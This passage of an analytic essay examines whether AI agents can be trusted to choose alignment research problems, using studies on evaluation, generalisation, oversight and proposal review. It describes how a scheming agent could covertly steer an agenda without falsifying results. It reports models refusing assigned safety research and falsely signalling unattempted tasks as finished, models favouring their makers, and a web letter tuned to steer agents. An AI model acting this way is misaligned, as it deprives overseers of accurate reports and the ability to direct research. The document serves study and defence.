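$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 9\%$$

A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave the risk at 9%. One favourable paper with the same error rate that didn't depend on the theory would reduce it to about 3%. The choice of the next question matters much more here than the number of studies, but agents that tend to extend their earlier work may keep using the same theory.

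The effective sample size, which corrects for several reviews of the same project, also applies to studies that share errors. If $n$ studies are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation $r$, together they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent studies. A hundred studies with a correlation of 0.2 are worth $100/20.8$, or about 4.8. A thousand are worth 4.98, and no number of studies can be worth more than five. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make the original hundred worth 9.2, so varying the questions and methods would help more than doing ten times as much work.

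The formula assumes that every pair of studies is equally correlated, but the real pattern may be more complicated. According to the paper, studies can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent, and correlations can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed this was impossible could fail at once.

Basing the assessment on a few key papers would simplify the calculation. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which evidence matters. The assessment then depends on which papers the agent chooses at the end of the research, as well as which problems were chosen at the beginning.

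Human researchers also share assumptions about what to study. Irving and Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a non-profit organisation that plans to pursue several approaches to alignment at once. Its founders believe that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They have an interest in saying so because they are raising money for the alternatives. But if they are right, agents that learn from this research will start with a narrow view of the field.

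### What people can evaluate

Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating alignment research. He points out that people can judge either a piece of work or the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. People often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research. They have less such evidence about AI agents, so they depend more on judging the work itself.

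How easily people can notice mistakes depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith calls the easiest kind to check "number go up", because the main question is whether a score improved. In "normal science", researchers have to judge whether an experiment was interesting and what its results mean, but they can test their ideas against new data or check the mathematics. Much alignment research is normal science. For instance, researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and other teams can repeat and extend that experiment.

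Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people have to judge before any experiment or proof can settle the matter. Typical examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. The category depends on how people judge the work, not how original it is, so Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count because it made predictions that physicists could test.

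Choosing the next experiment in a project is usually normal science, but deciding what to study for a year is closer to conceptual research, because the results that would show whether the choice was good arrive too late to inform it. Carlsmith says conceptual work can help with prioritising between experimental projects.

One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope is that alignment researchers can run experiments at computer speed and examine both a model's behaviour and its internal workings, while neuroscientists have much less access to the brain. Another is that companies also want AI systems to design products and cure diseases, so they have a commercial incentive to work out how to evaluate work that has no simple score. He acknowledges that the solution might come too late for alignment.

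Carlsmith also thinks people can aim for something easier than aligning a superintelligence. It would be enough to build AI systems that safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, and let them help with the rest. Jan Leike made an earlier version of this argument in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where he called such a system a minimal viable product. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building one mostly requires more of the experimental work that people already know how to evaluate.

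Automated experiments could improve how people evaluate conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from another field can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could also put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

This answer is good for tasks where researchers already know the right result, but weaker for problem selection, because nobody has a complete list of the questions that matter. The physicists in the string theory experiment would know what they were trying to reproduce, whereas people overseeing a research agenda often won't know what to look for.

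### People choose badly too

One objection to the argument by Bowkis and colleagues is that people make the same mistakes. The paper accepts this and cites the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves even though they had no good evidence for it. Alignment researchers today also have trouble agreeing on what is valuable. In *TASTE*, their agreement before discussion was near chance.

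If people can't reliably tell which of two research proposals is better, that is a strong reason not to assume they would set a better agenda than AI agents. Delegating the choice at least saves time if both choose equally badly. But such unreliable judgment would also weaken the case for human review as a safeguard, because the same people are unlikely to be good at noticing that a third proposal is missing.

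### Can later research correct the mistake?

Science often recovers from bad choices. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory, for example, led physicists to abandon the aether. Bowkis and colleagues say this kind of correction works well in physics, where researchers can test most ideas, but less well in fields such as psychology.

In alignment, outside review works best while mistakes are survivable. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Outside reviewers can therefore find weaknesses in a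 safety assessment, at least when a company gives them enough information and the models aren't yet very dangerous.

The same process may fail with more capable systems. If people deploy a misaligned agent because an assessment was too optimistic, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Success with today's models is encouraging, but it doesn't show that researchers have studied the problems that will matter later.

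Neglect of a question is also harder to correct than a faulty answer. Researchers who build on a faulty result may find that their own experiments don't work, and trace the problem back to that result. A missing study gives them nothing to build on, so people notice the gap only if someone happens to ask the question or the neglected danger causes harm. Anthropic happened to ask about its missing transcripts, because preparing material for an outside group made it look at its records again.

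### Training for tasks that nobody can grade

If people can't rely on correcting mistakes later, agents have to do well at hard-to-supervise tasks the first time. One proposal is to train them on related tasks that people can grade and hope that the ability carries over, which is called generalisation. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it becomes good at designing new ones.

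Carlsmith suggests checking this in steps. If people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train an agent on the first level and test it on the second. Success on the second is some evidence that the agent will also manage the third. He adds that people make confident predictions about untested situations all the time. For example, they expect that an acquaintance won't attack them if handed a kitchen knife.

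Bowkis and colleagues reply that a training task is only as good as the tests it is based on. If existing honesty tests don't reliably measure honesty, an agent that predicts their results perfectly may have learned little about honesty. They also don't accept AI systems' writing skill as evidence for this kind of generalisation, because people can judge writing fairly well and train models on those judgements.

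Irving described two cases of failed generalisation to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. In about 2022, DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that mostly avoided racist statements when it answered factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. In the other case, a Go program that trains only to beat a weak opponent learns tricks that work against that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. An agent that learns to satisfy a weak judge of research could go wrong in the same way.

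Newer models generalise better than Sparrow did, and Irving expects abilities on fuzzy tasks to lag by less than a few years. He thinks companies will keep collecting training data for tasks that are harder and harder to verify. But he is unsure whether good behaviour will carry over once people can no longer judge the work.

An agent's skill at choosing research problems is most likely to carry over to new choices that resemble past ones. Researchers could train an agent on completed projects and reward it for predicting which experiments turned out to be informative, which might make it better at choosing between experiments. But records of those projects cover only questions that somebody asked, so they provide little training in noticing questions everyone missed.

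### Getting AI systems to help with the judging

The other proposal is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work that they couldn't judge alone. The systems might break a hard question into easier ones or debate each other in front of a human judge. Breaking up a question works if the smaller questions are easier, but some may still call for difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. The answers also have to be combined, and according to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods don't deal well with answers whose errors are correlated.

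Beth Barnes found a further weakness of debate in experiments with human debaters at OpenAI. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the flaw. The honest debater could say there was probably a mistake somewhere, but couldn't point to it. Irving says researchers still have no good solution.

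A debate about a research agenda might help if one side earned points for naming an important question that the agenda left out. Judges can often recognise a good question they wouldn't have thought of. But if both debaters are copies of the model that wrote the agenda, they may miss the same questions it did.

Resolution expresses the hope that mathematical theory will provide another filter for choosing research directions. If a theory predicts that a method will fail, agents can avoid it, and experiments can show where the theory is wrong. Computers can also check proofs, so agents can do some of this work without relying on human approval. But someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving. Resolution says that models can't yet do this as well as the best researchers, and that some mistakes will be "very hard to catch" in any work that depends on research taste.

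Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. Another agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. If it succeeded, little would have been lost. People would have less to review, but they still wouldn't see any question that the original research had left out.

They also propose a test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. Researchers could adapt this test to problem selection by having the first team remove an entire line of research. The second team would then try to identify what was missing, and its success rate would show how much people can trust their sense that an agenda is complete.

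## Could a model's own leanings, or an outsider, steer the choice?

An agent can leave a question off its agenda by accident, because of a shared blind spot or a score that draws effort elsewhere, but something could also push its choices in a particular direction. Suppose the agent that divides its effort among sycophancy, invented citations and deception leaves deception out of next year's plan. Its training may have left it reluctant to work on the topic, or it may have a hidden aim that research on deception would threaten. The company that owns it, whoever wrote its instructions, or whoever wrote a web page it read may also have influenced the choice.

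The plan would look the same in all these cases, and also if the agent had drifted into it. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Retraining may remove a reluctance, but it won't stop the next web page from influencing the agent. Experiments have found leanings and outside influence, mostly in tasks much simpler than planning research, whereas the case for covert steering of an agenda so far rests only on argument.

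### Leanings that training leaves behind

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they picked. Given a short and a long version of the same task, models picked the short version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

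The models also chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from the website Quora. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome, which lowered a question's score by 310 points on the Elo scale. With a gap that size, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one with a more welcome answer about one time in seven.

Choosing between two short tasks is very different from planning a year of research. But if the same leanings carried over, an agent would neglect replications, data cleaning and questions such as whether its owner's safety training works. Using models from several companies might not help much, because the 20 models largely shared their preferences about types of question. Wang and colleagues also argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. For example, developers often reward models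 for doing tedious work, yet the models tended not to choose it, so a laboratory can't predict an agent's leanings just from what its training rewarded.

Models also seem to overvalue AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for advice on investments, careers, fields of study and new businesses. An AI option appeared in 75% of the lists the models gave, usually in first place, and in nearly every list about what to study. This alone doesn't show bias, because nobody knows how often AI should appear. The models' salary estimates are better evidence. When the researchers gave a job an AI-related title and changed nothing else, the estimates rose by about 10%, while the real AI jobs in the comparison paid only 2.7% more than matching jobs. Models that overestimate the rewards of AI careers might also overestimate the value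 of AI as a research topic, but the study didn't test this.

An agent's explanation of its choice may not reveal the leaning behind it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate was above a threshold or, in another version, below it. Claude models often revised their estimates until they reached the side that triggered the donation, while repeatedly writing that they were giving an honest answer. Alibaba's Qwen models were more open about aiming for the donation. The value of a research direction is also an estimate that nobody can look up, so an agent could adjust it in the same way until its preferred direction ranked first.

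Another of these tests is relevant to the weighted draw for spreading agents across projects. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities on a user's behalf. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could have used to randomize. A draw therefore works only if the agent accepts the result, and the agent's leanings can still affect the weights. The biases were often small, and the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results don't give a fair ranking of companies.

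### Why a hidden aim might favour the choice of questions

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways automated alignment research could fail. People may be unable to evaluate the work, or the agents may be scheming. A scheming agent would have good reasons to use the choice of research questions to advance its own aims.

A model that steered research through its choice of problems would be hard to catch, mainly because it wouldn't have to falsify anything. Suppose a model wanted to prevent people from learning how models conceal their goals. It could recommend worthwhile work on invented citations and carry it out honestly. Every paper would pass review, but research on concealed goals would receive less effort.

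The agent could also make a plausible case for almost any direction. Before discussion, the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed on the better of two proposals barely more often than chance. An agent that always argued for the worse proposal would therefore often find an expert who sincerely agreed with it. This fits the claim in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people struggle to supervise how a body of research is steered.

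A slight bias could steer a research agenda and be hard to detect. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two equally promising directions, one of which is research on detecting hidden goals. An honest agent would pick that direction half the time, and an agent steering away from it would pick it 40% of the time. Reviewers would need about 190 such choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test, and they would have to know that an honest agent would pick it half the time. Few laboratories make that many major decisions about their agenda in a year.

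This argument faces good objections. The agent would have to predict which research would threaten its aim, possibly years ahead, and current agents are not very good at judging even their own proposed experiments. It would also have to keep pushing in the same direction over many separate sessions, although copies of a model with the same aim could do this without communicating. Finally, an odd agenda is weak evidence of a hidden aim, because leanings and accidental drift can produce the same pattern. Someone who already suspects a model of scheming could think almost any list of priorities confirms it.

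### A test for sabotage that found refusals

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether models would undermine safety research. The institute had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Another AI model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's actions.

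Each task involved monitoring or changing the behaviour of an AI model. The researchers varied the purpose of the work, the type of work (such as writing training data or summarising experiments), whether the assistant was working on itself or on another model, and whether it worked alone. Some purposes were ordinary, such as improving a model's mathematics. The researchers chose others because earlier versions had reacted to them unusually. These included changing models' values and making them less inclined to preserve themselves or to report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities.

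The study found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a small share of the conversations, but people who read a sample of those judged them all to be false alarms. The models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in more than a quarter of cases, and Opus 4.5 did so in about an eighth. The researchers also assigned every task, so the study doesn't show which research the models would choose.

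The more relevant finding for problem selection is that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to do the safety research. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less. Souly and colleagues found three main reasons in the models' replies:

- **The purpose of the research.** The models objected, for example, that self-preservation was sometimes legitimate, or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing.
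- **Their own training.** When the work would change the assistant itself, the models sometimes wrote that people should do it, with proper approval.
- **The scale of the change.** Some tasks would directly affect models in public use. The models sometimes offered recommendations but would not make the changes themselves.

The purpose of the research mattered most. Telling the assistant it would be working on a different model did not change the overall refusal rate.

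The institute's staff also encountered such refusals in their own work, outside the simulations, though the evidence is only two anecdotes. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception. In another project, which aimed to make test transcripts look like ordinary use, it refused until a researcher wrote a document explaining why the work was important. Opus 4.5 refused even with that explanation.

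Some of these refusals are reasonable. Many people would want a model to insist on human approval before helping to train its successor. An open refusal is also much easier to deal with than covert steering, because someone can read the reason and give the task to a person.

Refusals can still change what a laboratory studies. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, people cost almost forty times as much per hour as agents, not counting hardware. At those rates, a topic that agents refuse becomes far more expensive to study, and a manager with a fixed budget may drop it even though nobody has decided that it is unimportant. Here, the models often refused work that would reduce a model's autonomy, so a laboratory that relied on them could neglect research on how to keep models under control.

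Refusals are also easier to miss when agents work alone. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often signalled that they had finished a task when they had not attempted it, so someone who only counted finished tasks would not notice the refusals. After two or three automatic reminders, the models sometimes reconsidered and did the work. An agent that writes its own list of topics might never need to refuse, because it could leave out those it would rather avoid.

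This reluctance isn't permanent. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, an April 2026 update by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, tested four newer Claude models. The two most recent, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, almost never refused. None of the four sabotaged research unprompted, though some continued sabotage that the researchers had written into the models' earlier work. All four sometimes left tasks partly unfinished, perhaps because they were reluctant or because the tasks were hard. Since refusals can change so much between versions, a laboratory that upgrades its agents may unintentionally change which topics get studied.

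### A letter written for agents

People outside the laboratory can also influence agents that search the web for advice. Averroes Labs tested this with the letter that recommends a weighted draw. The group asked about 5,300 agents, running on six Claude and GPT models, to find a research direction, and inserted a link to the letter into their search results. It made small changes over about 50 versions and recorded how many agents opened the letter and followed its method.

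The title mattered most. An early one began "if nobody gave you a topic", and 4 of 20 agents running on GPT-6 Astra followed the method. When the title offered advice on "how to pick a good research project" while many other agents are also choosing, 15 of 16 did. Chance would produce a gap this large in only about one comparison in 100,000, so trying fifty versions and reporting a striking result doesn't explain it. Fantl reports that a title that matched what the agent was searching for worked better than a persuasive argument in the text.

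Advice worked better than orders. When the title or opening line was an instruction to carry out the method, agents skipped the letter, and OpenAI's agents often responded that a web page had no authority over their task. Adding a request to pass the letter on to other agents also reduced the number of Claude Opus agents that used the method, from 56 of 105 to 29 of 105.

Many agents ignored the letter. None of the 221 OpenAI agents reviewing the literature opened it, whatever its title. Most Opus agents doing the same task opened it, but only 18 of 70 used the method. Agents were also less interested when they searched for general research advice and didn't think of themselves as AI agents. A page's influence therefore depends on what the agent is looking for when it finds the page.

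The experiment shows that an outsider can change *how* agents choose a project, but not that an outsider can make them choose a particular one. The letter is open about its purpose, leaves the options and weights to the agent, and tells agents to follow any direction a person has given them. Agents might be more suspicious of a page that promoted one topic or company. Averroes Labs also inserted the link into the results, whereas an ordinary page would have to rank highly enough for agents to find it.

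But someone with worse intentions could use the same trial and error. They could adjust a page's wording and test it on agents thousands of times, which would be far too slow and expensive with human readers. Fantl adds that future models may learn from his post during training. The advice would then influence an agent that had never visited the page, so checking the agent's browsing history wouldn't reveal the source.

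### Companies and sponsors

Sponsors were influencing the choice of research questions long before AI agents existed. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis of research projects funded by the food industry, in which 40% of the projects focused on lack of exercise and 10% on highly processed food. Even if every project were accurate, together they would still draw attention away from the sponsors' products.

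*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that business incentives also increasingly shape the research priorities of leading AI companies. According to a summary of the same work, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), fewer than one in twenty of the companies' papers examine what happens once an AI system reaches real users. An agent that looks for ideas in this literature will find few about deployed systems, even if nobody tries to steer the agent.

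Some models also favour the company that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own company's controversies more favourably than the story or the model's general tone could explain. The study found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale where 1 means a model always defends its own company and always condemns the others, the effect ranged from 0.04 for OpenAI to 0.15 for xAI. A bias that small is practically impossible to spot in a single conversation.

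Finke and Casper consider three explanations: the company intended the bias, it was a side effect of training, or the model developed a goal of protecting its maker. They can't distinguish between these using their data. At all four companies, the newest model showed the least bias, which could be real progress or a sign that newer models are better at recognising tests.

A bias like this could affect research when agents grade each other's work, because the grades help decide which ideas get more effort. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of several. Anthropic's agent scored answers labeled with an older Claude model's name higher than those labeled with an OpenAI model's name, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to be fair removed the bias from Anthropic's agent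 but not from OpenAI's. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), similar instructions made no difference to the bias in five of six experiments and reduced it only slightly in the other.

Whoever writes an agent's standing instructions can influence it more directly. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had models recommend flights to customers. The instructions suggested favouring airlines that paid a commission, but didn't require it. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. A company could similarly use a research agent's instructions to suggest favouring topics relevant to its products. The flight experiment suggests that many models might comply, but it didn't test how models choose research questions.

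Users can counteract this kind of influence, at least when shopping. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that asking for a table, the most effective short addition to a user's request, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table probably helps because it puts the prices side by side. A table of research directions could compare their costs, but nobody could fill in how much each answer would be worth.

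## How can people check a proposed problem before the work begins?

Reviewers can ask whether a proposed problem deserves the money without knowing what influenced the agent's choice, and asking costs least before any agent starts work. But at that point they have only a description to go on, and experts often misjudge descriptions. Good reviewers therefore ask the agent for commitments that people can check now or hold it to later.

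### One proposal, step by step

Suppose an AI company uses research assistants built on its own model. It checks some of their reports, tells the assistants in advance which ones, and finds invented citations in 5% of the reports it checks. An agent proposes to study whether assistants invent more citations when they believe nobody will check, and asks for $40,000 and six weeks.

The reviewer starts with the question and its purpose. The agent's draft gives the purpose as "improving honesty", which would justify almost any project. The reviewer sends it back, and the agent explains that the company relies on the 5% figure when deciding whether to release a new assistant. The figure is misleading if the assistants are more careful when they expect a check.

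The reviewer then asks what result would change a decision. They agree that if unchecked reports contain invented citations at least twice as often, the company will stop announcing its checks. If the result has probability $p$ of changing the decision, and the change would be worth $G$, the study is worth roughly

$$pG - \text{cost}$$

If the study has a 30% chance of leading to a change worth $100,000, the company should spend at most $30,000 on it, which is less than the proposed budget. If the company would stop announcing its checks whatever the study found, the study is worth nothing for this decision. This calculation assumes that the study gets the right answer, and it undervalues exploratory research, which often isn't tied to a decision. For exploratory work, the reviewer can ask which later questions the result would open or close.

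The agent also has to list the alternatives it considered and explain why it rejected them. It names a study of sycophancy, which another team is already doing, and a larger version of the same experiment. The reviewer notices that the company already checks 450 reports a month, so a simpler option would be to stop announcing half of those checks and compare the two groups.

The research itself could do harm. The agent had planned to publish 2,000 prompts that convince an assistant that nobody is watching. Someone could use them to train a model that behaves well only under observation. The simpler design would work without these prompts.

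The agent's budget covers computing but not the people who would verify the citations. The study needs about 435 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. At ten minutes per report, checking all 870 would take 145 hours. The simpler design would take two months but cost perhaps $5,000, because it uses checks the company already pays for.

Finally, the proposal needs a stopping rule. The study will end after two months, or after one if the unannounced checks have found no more invented citations than the announced ones. If the true rate were twice as high in unannounced checks, that would happen only about 3% of the time. The rule also allows the agent to report that it found nothing, so it has no reason to change the question to get a publishable paper. The reviewer approves the new version, and software locks the text, as Anthropic's software did with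 its agents' mini-papers. Check-ins during the run can then compare the agent's description of its goal with the approved one.

Existing systems use some of these checks. According to Gottweis and colleagues, Co-Scientist's default criteria are fit with the research goal, plausibility, novelty, testability and safety. These criteria suit a system that receives its goal from a scientist, but when an agent chooses its own questions, someone also has to ask whether the answers would matter.

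### Five hundred proposals and one winner

An AI agent could write 500 research proposals in a day, but reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take one person 167 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. AI reviewers would be much faster, but they disagree with each other. In one comparison in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave a system that generates research ideas a score of 77% against a rival, while Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 34%. However, both models preferred the same system on average across all the criteria.

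Even with enough time, the proposal with the best score is usually worse than it looks. This is the winner's curse. Suppose a proposal's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus a random review error $e$, both normally distributed around zero with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. The expected true quality of a proposal with score $s$ is

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

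If proposal quality and scoring error both have a standard deviation of 1, a proposal's expected quality is half its score. The highest-scoring of 100 proposals scores about 3.5 on average, so its expected quality is about 1.8. A laboratory that treats the score as a direct measure of quality will therefore expect about twice the quality it gets, on average. Review is still well worth doing, because a proposal picked at random has an expected quality of 0, and even the proposal with the highest true quality would average only 2.5.

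Real reviewers may be less accurate than this. Two reviewers with errors of this size would agree on the better of two proposals about 67% of the time, but the safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed only about 53% of the time before discussion. If random error alone explained the 53% figure, the winner's expected quality would be about 0.8.

Reviewing each proposal several times can help more than adding proposals. In the example with equal standard deviations, 167 hours is enough to review 500 proposals once each, and the winner's expected quality is 2.1. If the same time is spent on five independent reviews each for 100 proposals, the winner's expected quality is 2.3. This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes.

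Training a proposer on reviewers' approval makes the winner's curse worse. Training rewards whatever raises the score, including reviewers' errors as well as true quality. If reviewers overrate proposals with impressive mathematics, for instance, the proposer learns to add mathematics. Suppose this doubles the standard deviation of the error to 2 while true quality varies as much as before. The highest-scoring of 100 proposals now scores about 5.6, but its expected quality falls to 1.1.

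Several aids, such as debate and forecasting, could help people use their reviewing time better, but researchers have tested them mostly on easier tasks than choosing a problem. Debate experiments usually test whether judges can identify the correct answer, and forecasting experiments test predictions of how well a method will do at a task that people have set.

### Contracts and pilot experiments

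A prototype called fab is meant to help one person make sense of research by many agents working in parallel. The person writes a research contract, a partly structured description of the question. Each agent returns its results, code, logs and a report in a bundle. The developer's impression is that writing a careful contract is worth the effort, and that loosely telling agents to investigate a topic tends not to work.

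There is little evidence for fab. It has had only a few runs, each with three agents, and the results were mediocre. Its developer doesn't yet prefer it to working with the agents directly. A person supplies the question, so these runs didn't test problem selection. But the same format would suit an agent's own proposal. The contract would record the purpose, the decision at stake and the stopping rule, and the bundle would let people check whether the agent kept to them. A stricter format makes proposals easier to compare but may discourage unusual ones.

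Zitnik suggests a similar arrangement for biomedicine, in which scientists choose the experiments and AI records the hypothesis behind each result.

Reviewers can judge a proposed problem better from the results of a cheap pilot experiment than from a description alone. Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist's proposals on cells before anyone paid for larger studies. When they asked it for leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence, experts picked three candidates to test, and one inhibited the cancer cells. In a search for treatments for liver scarring, two of three candidates worked in miniature livers grown from human cells.

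A successful pilot can still be misleading. One drug, binimetinib, inhibited leukaemia cells, but it had already shown limited benefit on its own in a trial with patients who had received many treatments. Gottweis and colleagues report that the system proposed it for newly diagnosed patients, for whom nobody has yet shown that it works.

A pilot can also be too small to answer the question. In the citation example, a pilot with 50 reports in each group would detect a doubling less than one time in five. It could show whether two people agree on what counts as an invented citation, but it would reveal little about how often assistants invent them. Pilots test whether a project can work, but they don't show whether its question matters. Requiring one for every proposal would favour questions that can be tested quickly.

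### Forecasts that people score later

An agent can also predict the result of the work before it begins, and people can score the prediction afterwards. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people and models could predict which of two ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, had done better on several benchmarks.

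Five experts in language processing judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgement. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. Individual experts agreed with the majority in 75.1% of cases, only a little above the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random.

A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and could search for papers was right on 64.4% of the same pairs. It got 29 pairs right, only seven more than the experts, so the size of its lead is uncertain. Its accuracy was 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on unpublished ideas. Leading models of the time without this training did no better than chance.

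Newer models can forecast without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models predict the effect of 269 changes to small machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right for 82% of the changes. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the results, so it was about as accurate as the reviewer in the winner's-curse example. Bansal and colleagues estimate that, on average, the idea the model ranks first would deliver about 70% of the gain from the best idea.

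The models showed no sign of overrating their own ideas, so an agent's forecasts for its own proposals may be as useful as another model's. However, every run took less than 15 minutes, and the forecasters could read the finished code. A proposal under review usually has no code yet, and the three strongest models' forecasts were somewhat less accurate without it. Accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's forecasts had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for a program that detects abusive comments but 0.39 for one that identifies dog breeds.

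Keeping a record of past results makes forecasts better. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models. They measured how well a model's ranking of new experiments matched the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Giving the model records of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average from 0.51 to 0.77. When the model had to pick three experiments out of 16, it lost 58% less gain from missing the best one if it had the records. In one setting where they compared 13 models, the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them.

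The records may be more useful to the forecaster than to the agent that proposes ideas, since the agents in *Fork-and-Flush* did better without their earlier conversation. A laboratory could therefore give the full history only to the agent that makes forecasts, though nobody appears to have tested this.

In the citation example, suppose the agent gives a 70% chance that the rate will double and the reviewer gives 30%. If the rate doesn't double, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.49 and 0.09. One result is weak evidence, but after several dozen the company will know whose forecasts to trust. The forecasts are useful even before then. If both had given a 98% chance, they would probably learn little from the study. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a researcher who can predict a result accurately can save the computing for experiments whose outcome is uncertain.

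Scoring works only for proposals that someone carries out. A laboratory that never runs a rejected proposal can't find out which rejections were mistakes, so it should run a few. All these studies tested forecasts of results, but an agent could predict the answers to trivial questions perfectly and still be a poor judge of which questions matter.

### Debate between proposers

A reviewer could have two agents argue for different ideas instead of reading one agent's case for its own. The largest recent test of debate with human judges, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), supports the general approach. In it, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments.

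After people read a debate, the share who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The share started below 50% partly because the study included many people who began with a false belief about the topic. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate was less reliable with weaker AI models as judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose with debate from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a weaker model will judge debates as well as a person. The debates were at most 600 words long, so reading one per proposal would add only a few minutes to each review.

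These experiments used questions with correct answers, as did *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which the judge decides whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right. Two other systems use debate at a stage closer to choosing a problem. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), one agent proposes risky hypotheses, another considers the time and hardware available, and a third looks for weaknesses. A fourth turns the discussion into two to four testable hypotheses. The system uses several agents because a single agent tends to confirm its own ideas. Gottweis and colleagues found that simulated debate improved Co-Scientist's ranking of hypotheses and made it less sensitive to the order in which they appeared. In both systems, the agents debated hypotheses rather than which problem was worth pursuing.

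For the citation proposal, a second agent might argue that the company should build a tool to check every citation automatically. The first could reply that the tool would catch papers that don't exist but miss real papers that don't support the claim they're cited for. The choice then depends on which kind of error is more common, and the reviewer can look through fifty past errors to see. A debate like this can be useful even if the reviewer distrusts both agents, because it turns a vague judgement about importance into a question that someone can check.

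### Writing a list before reading the agent's

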